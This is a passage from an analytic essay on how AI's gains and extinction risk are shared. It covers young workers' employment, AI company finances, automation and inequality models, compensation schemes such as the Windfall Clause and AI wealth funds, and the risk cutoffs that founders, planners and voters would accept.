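Higher productivity can make it harder for beginners to find jobs. If each call-centre agent can handle 15 percent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs 13 percent fewer agents, and the easiest way to reduce their number is to stop hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such effects in the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company, which cover millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, was 19 percent lower than it would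 have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, the gap for young workers was 13 percent.

Critics objected immediately, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and the cause is still in dispute. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites research led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that the market for entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Any slowdown in hiring hurts young people first because they are looking for their first jobs, so the gap between young and experienced workers does not prove that AI is responsible. But the gap kept widening until mid-2026, which is harder to explain by a shock that began in 2022. AI is therefore probably part of the cause, though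 the payroll data cannot show how large a part. They also do not show how many of the missing young programmers found other work, or what it paid.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI had almost no effect on its users' earnings or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. AI saved its users about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or recorded hours of more than 1 percent. The surveys took place before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. They also covered people who already had jobs, so they could miss graduates whom firms never hired.

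Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users of Claude and found that people early in their careers were the most worried about losing their jobs and gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The sample was far from typical, since about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. People who have already lost their work to AI are also unlikely to answer a survey about how they use AI at work.

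### Revenue, profit and market value

Users appear to receive far more from AI than they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues compared their surplus estimate of $172 billion with the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on generative AI tools in 2025. For 2024, Collis and Brynjolfsson had estimated a surplus of $97 billion and US revenue of about $7 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They took this as a sign that AI resembles the earlier innovations Nordhaus studied, whose inventors kept only a tiny part of the value.

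The comparison leaves out what businesses pay, and AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly since it was made. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 securities filing.

Revenue overstates what developers gain, though, because they spend huge sums on chips, electricity and staff. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November 2026, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it received. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, and by that measure neither company captured anything that quarter. Investors are in effect paying for part of the users' surplus, although much of the spending goes on building future systems rather than serving present customers. That surplus could shrink if developers raised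 their prices or limited free use.

Some of the money investors put into AI becomes profit for suppliers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI systems, made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025. A technology can therefore make its suppliers' owners very rich before its developers make a profit.

A company's market value is what investors would pay now for a claim on its future profits. When it rises, shareholders become richer immediately, even if the company is losing money, but nobody has produced anything extra yet. Adding the later profits to that rise would count the same gain twice. If the profits never arrive, whoever then holds the shares bears the loss. In 2025, the richest tenth of American households owned nearly nine-tenths of all shares, and the poorer half owned about 1 percent, according to the Federal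 Reserve's data on household wealth.

### Smaller wage gaps and larger wealth gaps

AI could reduce wage inequality because, unlike earlier automation, it can do much of the work of well-paid people. It could also increase wealth inequality, because those people own most of the capital. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) combines the two effects in a model for the IMF.

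In a survey of 28,588 British employees from 2016 to 2020, about 60 percent of workers near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) were in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent near the bottom (the 10th percentile). The top tenth also depended least on wages, had the most wealth and held more of it in risky assets with high returns, such as company shares.

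Rockall and colleagues then adapted the model by Moll and colleagues, in which automation permanently raises the return on wealth. When machines take over some of the tasks in an occupation, three things happen:

- Wages fall for the workers whose tasks the machines now do.
- Firms need more capital, which raises the return for people who own it.
- The economy becomes more productive, which raises wages generally.

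The table shows how each technology changes the Gini coefficient, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Technology | Inequality in wages | Inequality in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |
| AI | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |

These calculations assume that the two technologies work in the same way and affect the same amount of work. For each technology, Rockall and colleagues selected the most exposed occupations that together make up 30 percent of all hours worked, so the difference in wages comes entirely from who holds those jobs. The results are therefore not a forecast for an AI that can do most work.

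The fall in wage inequality is the less certain result. Many well-paid jobs involve responsibilities that make AI more likely to help workers than replace them. When Rockall and colleagues allowed for this, high earners lost less and low earners gained less or even lost, so wage inequality fell by less, if it fell at all. The payroll data also give little support to the idea that high earners lose first, since the workers missing from exposed occupations are beginners, not their senior colleagues.

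The increase in wealth inequality persisted under different assumptions. It was larger when firms could choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves more money. In that version, a 15 percent tax on capital reduced both kinds of inequality but also cut output by 27 percent, almost twice the loss with earlier automation. The data exclude entrepreneurs and the self-employed, who include many of the richest people, so the model may understate the effects at the very top.

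### If machines could do all the work

The IMF model describes machines that take over some tasks. Economists disagree much more about what would happen if machines took over nearly all tasks. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that almost all income would then go to the owners of capital. If AI and robots can fully replace workers, extra capital no longer pushes up wages as it did in Britain after 1840. Savings can grow without limit, and the families that start with the most wealth and earn the highest returns on it pull further ahead. The French economist Thomas Piketty had warned that inherited wealth would come to dominate the economy. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past but would be right if AI and robots fully replaced workers.

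Their conclusion depends on machines replacing workers completely. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides by Jones (2025), presents a model that Jones built with two colleagues, in which the result can be very different if machines fall slightly short of that. Production requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines take over more tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain. Those tasks are scarce and essential, so people pay a great deal for them. Through this effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, labour can keep two-thirds of national income even as the number of human tasks shrinks towards zero.

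A simplified case shows how it works. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of one-half in Jones's formula), output is

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

and labour receives the fraction Y × (1−β)²/L. The table starts with machines doing half the tasks and labour receiving two-thirds of income. Capital, output and wages are multiples of their starting values.

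| Tasks done by machines | Capital | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1 |
| 90% | 25 | 14 | 38% | 8 |
| 90% | 81 | 25 | 67% | 25 |
| 100% | 81 | 61 | 0.6% | 0.56 |

When machines do 90 percent of the work, wages rise enormously, and labour keeps its two-thirds share of income if there is enough capital. When machines can also do the last tenth, output more than doubles, but wages fall to little more than half their starting value because a worker can earn only as much as an equivalent machine. A small difference in what AI can do therefore determines whether workers receive most of the gains or none. Jones notes that labour's constant share is a long-run result that holds only as automation becomes nearly complete and may not describe any modern economy.

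The risk cutoff depends more on the wage than on the labour share. With γ = 2, someone with average consumption who lives only on wages would accept a 12.8 percent risk in the second row of the table, where the labour share falls to 38 percent, and a 13.8 percent risk in the third, where it doesn't fall. They would accept no risk in the fourth row, but owning even a little capital would change that. The poorer half of American households own about 2 percent as many shares per household as the average. A worker who owned 2 percent of the average amount of capital in this example would be 2.4 times as rich after full automation as before, and would accept a risk of almost 9 percent. This assumes that the worker's share of all capital stays the same. Trammell and Patel doubt that it would, because much of the growth could go to private companies in which ordinary savers cannot invest.

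The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), considered a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguished bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though some supplementary work may remain for people. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Jobs that take a great deal of computing power to reproduce could still pay well, but total income would grow far beyond wages.

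A common hope for workers is that people will continue to prefer human musicians, athletes or carers, a possibility Jones mentions in his slides. Such preferences could preserve many jobs, but in Restrepo's model they cannot preserve labour's share of income unless the economy's growth depends on that work.

### Signs that would separate the forecasts

The share of GDP that goes to computing would be an early sign. Jones shows that information technology has stayed at roughly 2 to 3 percent of US GDP since 1985, even though computers are now everywhere, because their prices fell so fast. Spending on AI should also stay fairly small after the initial data centres are built if the remaining human tasks continue to hold back growth, but its share of GDP should keep rising for decades if AI can replace people in nearly everything. A few years of heavy investment would fit either forecast.

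Pay in the occupations that AI has automated most would be better evidence. If AI writes most of a company's software but engineers still have to decide what to build and check that it works, those engineers should become more valuable. If AI can do those tasks too, their pay should fall towards the cost of running the AI. The payroll study found no comparable employment gap among experienced workers, which fits the first forecast better, but AI may just take longer to learn their work. Beginners' prospects could also recover if firms realized that they had stopped training the experts they would need later.

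The national labour share is a weaker guide because it falls both in the second row of the table, where workers become eight times richer, and in the last row, where they become poorer. Economists would need to look at it together with real wages. The IMF model predicts more specifically that wages at the top should fall relative to wages at the bottom while the return on wealth rises. If top wages rose as well, AI would probably be helping high earners more than replacing them.

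Trammell and Patel's forecast about families depends on who owns AI as well as on what it can do. The forecast would look more likely if most of the rise in AI companies' value came before ordinary savers could buy shares, and if large fortunes kept earning higher returns than small ones. Broad ownership through pension funds would make it less likely, even if machines eventually did all the work.

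## People who lose, and whether the winners can compensate them

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change passes the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. AI that raises total consumption passes the weaker test, but people who lose their wages are still worse off unless the winners actually compensate them.

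### When nine people in ten become poorer

In the earlier example, one person in ten gained from AI and the other nine stayed at 1. Suppose instead that the nine fall to 0.75 and the winner rises to 93.25, so that average consumption still rises tenfold. With γ = 2, average well-being drops from 6 to 5.8, and the planner refuses AI even if it carries no risk of extinction. Making the winner infinitely rich would not change the decision. A fall of only 10 percent for each of the nine is enough to cancel out unlimited wealth for the tenth. (Under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the planner would still accept a risk of up to 3.1 percent.)

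Compensation would cost the winner very little. The nine lose 2.25 between them and the winner gains 92.25, so a tax of 2.4 percent on that gain would cover their losses. Even if nine-tenths of the revenue were wasted, a tax of 24 percent would be enough.

The table shows the planner's cutoff with γ = 2 when the government taxes a tenth of the winner's gain and shares the money equally among the nine.

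| Before any transfer | No tax | 10% tax, nothing wasted | 10% tax, half wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine stay at 1 | 1.6% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| The nine fall to 0.75 | Refuses at any risk | 7.6% | 4.5% |

In the top row, the tax doubles the consumption of the nine if none of the money is wasted, just as halved prices did in the earlier example. They would then accept a risk of up to 7.7 percent, or 5.3 percent if half the money is wasted. The winner's cutoff stays at about 14 percent throughout, because the tax barely affects someone that rich.

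### When innovation can benefit everyone

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) starts from an ideal world in which people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Workers would be insured against falling wages, the winners would pay them, and everyone would support new technology. On this view, compensating workers replaces insurance that a perfect market would have sold them, so it does not interfere with the market.

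No real market could have sold this insurance. Earlier generations could not describe AI well enough to write a contract about it, and a worker who wanted cover today would face a high premium because the danger is already real. The natural sellers are the people who expect to gain from AI. They know more about AI than the buyers do, and they would have little reason to innovate if they had to pay out all their gains.

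Without insurance, whether the winners can compensate the losers can depend heavily on how much money redistribution wastes when the total gain is small, though waste matters little when the gain is tenfold. Suppose ten people each consume one unit, and average consumption then rises by 1 percent while nine of them lose 5 percent. The winner gains 0.55 units and the other nine lose 0.45 in total, so full compensation is impossible if more than about 18 percent of the money transferred is wasted. Losses are therefore harder to compensate when automation displaces many workers but raises output only slightly, as much of the automation since 1980 has done, than when it raises output enormously.

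Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a case in which everybody can lose. When farming became more productive in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, food prices and farm incomes collapsed. Many farmers could not borrow enough to move to the cities, and they could no longer afford manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression but don't suggest that AI will necessarily have the same effect.

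They are fairly optimistic about the cost of compensating workers, because part of the winners' gain is a windfall. In their model, output depends on capital, K, and on the total of human labour, H, and machine labour, M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million a year using existing capital, with half the income going to wages and half to the owners of the capital. If someone adds a machine that does the work of one person, its owner earns roughly $50,000. Labour is now slightly more plentiful, so each worker's pay falls by about $250, or $25,000 in all. Existing capital is slightly scarcer relative to labour, so its owners gain the same $25,000. The government could tax away that windfall and give it to the workers, and the machine's owner would still have that $50,000.

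A tax on capital that people have already built cannot stop them from building it. But the government would have to distinguish old capital from new, and investors who expected it to tax the next windfall might invest less. A tax on land avoids this problem because nobody can respond by producing less land. If machines and buildings become easy to reproduce, Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gains to go eventually to the owners of land and other scarce resources, which would make the gains easier to tax.

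Governments may not levy the tax. Innovators as a group might benefit from supporting redistribution, since workers who lose have good reason to oppose new technology, as the Luddites opposed textile machinery. But each innovator does better by avoiding tax and leaving others to pay. As innovators get richer, they can also use their money to influence politics. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers may reasonably disbelieve innovators who promise to help once they are rich enough but say they are "not quite rich enough yet".

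### Paying people to bear a risk of extinction

Nobody can compensate people for extinction after it happens, so the winners could only offer them something in advance: a better life for everyone if AI goes well, in return for accepting the danger. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises a paper in which Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn call this "universal benefit". They argue that a person forced to take a risk should get a share of any reward, and an existential risk involves everyone, so everyone should get a share.

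With γ = 2, a person who starts at 1 will accept a risk δ if their consumption after a success is at least

c = 1 / (7 − 6/(1 − δ))

The table applies this to the nine people who would otherwise stay at 1.

| Risk of extinction | Consumption each of the nine would need | Tax on the winner's gain, nothing wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.46 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 20% |
| 13% | 9.7 | 87% |

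At a 5 percent risk, a small tax could make all ten people willing to go ahead. The tax needed rises steeply as the risk increases. Above 13.0 percent, no division of the gains could persuade everyone, because 13.0 percent is the highest risk each person would accept if they all became ten times richer.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn expected the necessary sums to become trivial. For example, according to the notes on their paper, 0.00001 percent of GDP might provide everyone with $40,000 a year. For eight billion people, that would require a world economy roughly 30 million times the size of today's, so the example is no guide to the next few decades.

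Some losses may also be impossible to compensate. The argument that taxes and transfers can correct the distribution of gains afterwards relies on the second welfare theorem, which holds only under certain conditions. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that highly capable AI could break those conditions. People might lose control over parts of their lives in ways that no quantity of goods could make up for. AI might also change what people want, in which case their satisfaction with the compensation would be little evidence that it was adequate. Perrier's argument is theoretical and does not show that either will happen, but it means that a calculation based only on consumption could understate the losses.

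### Why a household might block AI that raises output

A numerical example in Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* shows how an uninsured household might block AI. AI agents wrote the paper from a page and a half of Chen's instructions. Chen then chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand.

In the example, households consume 70 percent of what the economy produces, and the owners of private AI capital consume the rest. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half. If humanity survives the leap, there is a 70 percent chance that households more than double their consumption and a 30 percent chance that they lose a quarter of it. Households can also stop AI for good by permanently giving up 1 percent of their consumption.

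The households choose to stop AI, although total output rises whichever way the leap turns out. If they could buy shares in the private AI companies, their consumption would rise by half in either case, and they would let AI go ahead.

The example uses a curvature of 10, far above the values in the risk models. Ignoring extinction and the cost of stopping AI, households with a curvature below about 5 would welcome the leap. Chen therefore shows that a very cautious household could reasonably block AI, but not that typical households would.

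Chen's warning that the general proposition holds only without extinction risk also matters for this example, which includes a 5 percent chance that the leap kills everyone. The example assigns extinction a utility of zero, but its utility function lacks Jones's constant ū, so every possible life has negative utility and extinction counts as an improvement. Removing the extinction risk takes away this false benefit of AI, so the households would still block it.

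Government transfers could replace the missing market in shares. In Chen's second example, a much larger leap makes the economy ten times bigger but cuts households' share from 70 percent to 3.5 percent, which halves their consumption. The government then takes 30 percent of the AI owners' consumption and wastes 27 percent of what it takes. Households still end up consuming 3.5 times as much as before the leap. With the same tax and waste, the smaller leap would leave them only about 5 percent better off.

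This supports the idea that rapid growth makes compensation affordable, but the model assumes that the tax does not reduce the size of the leap and that the government can still collect it. The owners would then control more than 96 percent of all consumption, which might make them hard to tax. Chen suggests designing such transfers in advance.

### Contracts to give away a windfall

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Their illustrative version works like income tax bands:

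| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

For example, a company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion under the clause, or about a tenth of its profit. Shared among ten billion people, this would be only $49 each, far too little to replace most people's wages. If it went to the poorest tenth, they would get about $490 each, which could transform the life of someone living on $800 a year.

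The main advantage of the Windfall Clause is that it can fund payments to people in any country without a treaty or a world government. Companies would also commit to it while huge profits still seem unlikely, so the promise costs them little. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that companies will be less willing to sign as such profits become more likely.

The contract would be harder to enforce than to sign. A company that owed large sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might use its money and technology to defeat lawsuits or corrupt officials. They have better answers to ordinary evasion. The contract could count the profits of all subsidiaries, and if a company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. Investors might still prefer firms that had not signed. To reduce this problem,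 signatories could donate shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits.

Another problem is that the trigger depends on the profits of a single company. If one company earned 9 percent of world output, it would donate 1.6 percent of world output. If ten companies earned 0.9 percent each, they would together donate only 0.08 percent, a twentieth as much, though the total profits would be the same and just as many workers might have lost their jobs. Workers could also lose their wages many years before any company reached the threshold.

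### Public funds and capital accounts

A public wealth fund avoids some of these difficulties by owning part of the companies from the start. In June 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

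For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, an extra $1,000 a year justifies a risk of 0.4 percent with γ = 2. Compensating the same person for a 5 percent risk would take about $18,500 a year, so the fund would have to be worth about 18 times as much as one that pays $1,000. That could happen if AI became as valuable as its developers hope. Shares in AI companies should also pay most when AI takes over most work, so the dividend would tend to rise when people needed it, without an official having to decide when to raise it.

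A fund that already holds shares is more credible than a promise to share profits later, though a future government could still sell the shares or spend the money on something else. The shares could also lose value. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear those losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the dividend would still shrink with their value. A one-time tax would also miss companies that do not exist yet, the same gap that leaves Chen's households exposed.

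Giving the public a stake in AI companies has support on both sides of American politics. In a survey covered in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

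Critics quoted by The Center Square said the Sanders bill would drive AI companies abroad. Sanders points to the funds in Norway and Alaska as precedents, but Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. Oil companies, for example, cannot move Norway's oil fields to another country to escape a tax.

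Nearly all of these funds would pay people in only one country. The Sanders dividend is for Americans, and the National AI Dividend Fund that the British politician Liam Byrne proposed in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) is for Britain. A country without large AI companies has little stock to tax. People in other countries would face the same risk of extinction as Americans but receive nothing from the Sanders fund. If its $350 billion a year were shared equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. That is too little to change most Americans' minds about a dangerous technology, but it would raise consumption by about 5 percent for someone living on $800 a year.

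Universal basic capital gives each person assets of their own instead of a claim on a public fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* presents the case that if income increasingly goes to those who own the machines, more people need to own them. In the earlier example of full automation, even 2 percent of the average capital holding was enough to leave a worker better off. An account in a person's name is also politically harder to take back than a line in the government's budget is to cut. But if the government opens accounts only for newborn children, a 45-year-old who loses a job next year gets nothing.

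### Taxing capital, land or computing

Governments could instead wait and tax the gains when they appear. They would not need to predict which companies will succeed, and they could tax firms that do not exist yet. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that high taxes on extreme fortunes do much harm. They argue that Bill Gates would probably have worked and invested just as much if he had known in advance that the government would take half of everything he earned above $10 billion.

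A general tax on capital is riskier. In the International Monetary Fund's model, a 15 percent tax reduced inequality but also cut output by 27 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument supports taxing windfalls on existing assets, or things people cannot make more of, such as land. It gives less support to a tax on computing, because companies would respond by building fewer data centres or putting them elsewhere. Someone worried about extinction might welcome fewer data centres, but then the tax would raise less money for compensation.

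Taxing computing could also raise wages. In Restrepo's model of full automation, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, so they would rise if the tax raised the price employers pay for computing.

All these taxes depend on a future government that is willing and able to collect them, and each government spends mainly on its own residents. The taxes are also worth less if they start late. If the nine fall to 0.75 and the 10 percent tax starts only after 20 years, the planner's cutoff is 4.2 percent instead of 7.6 percent, at the 2 percent discount rate used before.

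### What AI companies have proposed

AI companies have begun to publish plans of their own. In 2025 Anthropic set out nine categories of policy ideas, arranged by how badly AI might disrupt the economy. It followed them in June 2026 with an Economic Policy Framework, announced in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which ties its recommendations to the US unemployment rate. The Decoder lists the main measures:

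| Unemployment | Measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts from birth, wage insurance, training subsidies |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits and help with basic needs |
| Above historic highs | New sources of tax, basic income, AI wealth funds |

A trigger fixed in advance is better than a vague promise to act later, but unemployment is a poor measure of who is losing. The rate was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published the plan (Fortune, 2026), so an ordinary recession could set off the first stage. If displaced workers took worse-paid jobs, the nine could fall to 0.75 without any rise in unemployment. British workers had jobs during the decades when their wages hardly grew. A trigger based on typical workers' wages, or on those wages together with labour's share of income, would better measure who is losing.

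Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*. The company says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but has not said what that share would be. Congress would have to pass the tax.

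OpenAI published similar ideas in April 2026, including a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), safety nets that would start automatically. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". It has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them, but the document does not commit the company to giving up any shares or profits.

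Fortune (2026) reported in January that all of Anthropic's cofounders have committed to giving 80 percent of their wealth to philanthropy. This is a larger share than the windfall clause would take, and the money can go to people in other countries. But the donors choose who receives it, so a worker who has lost a job has no claim on it. The commitment also doesn't cover the company's other shareholders.

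### Whether sharing the gains justifies more danger

A 10 percent tax raised the planner's cutoff for extinction risk in the one-in-ten example from 1.6 to 8.4 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the planner refuses AI without the tax and accepts it with the tax, although the technology is equally dangerous in both cases. Anyone who persuades the public that AI's gains will be shared therefore also strengthens the case for accepting a risk of extinction.

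Giving the public a share of AI profits could change how governments treat AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the windfall clause may appeal to companies partly because people who expect to benefit might press governments "to avoid interfering with these firms". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a public stake would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. A government that depends on AI dividends might also hesitate to halt a dangerous project.

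The higher cutoff is still sensible, within limits. People accept risks from surgery or travel because they expect to benefit, and it would be strange if a model's cutoff were the same whether or not they did. Sharing also brings the planner closer to the majority, because the nine who make up that majority would accept almost as much risk as the planner once they receive the money. Because a good outcome is now better for more people, each percentage point of risk that safety work removes is worth about 7 percent more to the planner.

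It is dangerous to treat promised compensation as if it were certain to be paid. If there is a one-in-four chance that the tax will be collected, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 3.4 percent, and the nine would accept only 2 percent. If the nine would fall to 0.75 without the tax, they would need at least a 43 percent chance of getting the money to accept AI even if it carried no extinction risk. People who doubt that governments or companies will keep their word can therefore accept the model and still reject AI.

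The models are useful for comparing ways of dividing the gains, since they show how much a modest transfer matters and how little the winners would miss it. They are much less suitable for justifying a decision to go ahead, because people would face the danger before they received any compensation, and they might never receive it. A careful planner would count shares that people already own and taxes already in law, and would weight promises by the chance that someone will keep them. By that standard, most of the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would barely raise the cutoff yet.

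## Those who decide and those who bear the risk

A company that builds AI keeps part of the gain if the technology works, while everyone shares the loss if it kills humanity. Economists call the risk to everyone else an externality, a cost that people impose on others without paying for it. Pollution is the standard example. Extinction differs from most pollution because it would also kill the people who cause it, which gives a developer some reason to be careful. But the developer's own life is only one of about eight billion that it puts at risk.

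### Four ways to decide

In the example of the ten people who all start at 1, one rises to 91 if AI succeeds. If this winner owns the AI company and the risk of extinction is 10 percent, then with γ = 2, going ahead raises the winner's expected score from 6 to 6.29 and lowers everyone else's from 6 to 5.4. A winner who considers only their own life would go ahead, even though the other nine together lose nearly 19 times as much as the winner gains.

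The table shows the highest risk that four kinds of decider would accept, with γ = 2.

| Who decides | One in ten gains | The same, after a 10% tax shared among the nine | Everyone becomes ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| A planner who adds up well-being | 1.6% | 8.4% | 13% |
| A majority vote | 0 | 7.7% | 13% |
| Unanimous consent | 0 | 7.7% | 13% |

If everyone gains equally, it makes no difference who decides. If only one of the ten people gains, that person accepts almost nine times as much risk as the planner does, and the other nine accept none.

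Majority vote and unanimous consent give the same answer here only because nine of the ten people are in the same position. If six people shared the total gain, each would rise to 16 and accept a risk of up to 13.5 percent. They could outvote the other four, even though the planner would accept at most 8.6 percent. A majority can therefore choose too much risk as well as too little.

At $10 million per statistical life, a 1 percent risk of death costs each American $100,000. For 340 million Americans, the external cost is $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year, and no developer has to pay it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a market failure, and adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts,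 respondents held developers and governments mainly responsible for most of the risks. The study points out that a developer who slows down bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large.

### A founder who is already rich

The winner in the example starts with average consumption, but people who run AI companies are usually rich already. Suppose a founder consumes 1,000 times the US average, or $40 million a year, and expects to consume ten times as much if AI succeeds. With γ = 2, the founder's score rises from 6.999 to 6.9999, and the cutoff is 0.013 percent. Infinite wealth would raise the cutoff only to 0.014 percent. Under logarithmic utility, the cutoff for the same tenfold gain is 15 percent.

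With γ = 2, a selfish founder would be far more cautious than the planner in any column of the table. They would refuse to build an AI that made all of humanity ten times richer at a risk of 1 percent. The externality leads to too much risk only if the person who decides still has a lot to gain.

Many leaders of AI companies appear to accept a risk much higher than the founder's cutoff of 0.013 percent. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance that AI destroys humanity at roughly 10 to 25 percent, while continuing to develop it. Those estimates are about 800 to 2,000 times the cutoff. Money alone would justify a 10 percent risk only if the founder's γ were about 1.07 or lower. At a γ of 1.5, the cutoff is 0.5 percent.

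Founders might have almost logarithmic utility, but that doesn't fit well with how rich people spend. Most of a billionaire's wealth is in shares, and ten times as many shares would probably not lead to ten times as much consumption. Founders more likely want something other than consumption, or see the choice differently.

### Longer life

Longer life is one such motive, because a rich person gains as much from extra years as anyone else. If AI halved the founder's annual risk of death and changed nothing else, the cutoff would be about 25 percent at the discount rates in Jones's model. That is nearly 2,000 times the cutoff if AI only made the founder ten times richer. A founder would probably also be among the first to get a new treatment.

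In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He presents these cures as benefits for humanity and does not say that he wants to extend his own life. Still, for a founder or anyone else who expects access to the cures, the argument justifies a far higher risk than any argument about wealth could.

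### Status and the wish to be there

Status could also matter to someone who has everything money can buy. For the founder to accept a 10 percent risk with γ = 2, winning would have to add about 0.8 points to every year of life. Going from average US consumption to infinite wealth adds 1 point, so being first would have to matter about 80 percent as much as that. A planner would give this motive little weight, since one founder can rise in rank only if another falls.

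The desire for prestige is difficult to document because people rarely have a reason to admit to it. In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that people would build great companies in the meantime. Gilson (2024), who recounts the remark, writes that Altman did not appear to be joking and that he then announced he had funded a venture in AI safety research. The quotation shows that he was thinking about companies and extinction together, but not that he wanted the prestige of running such a company.

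Musk has expressed something closer to curiosity. At a demonstration of xAI's chatbot Grok 4, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). Someone who values witnessing the arrival of superhuman AI gets part of the reward even if it ends badly. Jones's formula omits this reward because it assigns every extinction a value of zero.

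### Different beliefs about the risk

Some people build AI because they think the danger is tiny. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates, which they took from a list compiled by the campaign group PauseAI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the danger below 0.01 percent, which is low enough even for the founder with γ = 2. A group of skilled forecasters put it at 0.38 percent, which is too high for that founder. People who give such numbers in interviews may have different events and time periods in mind.

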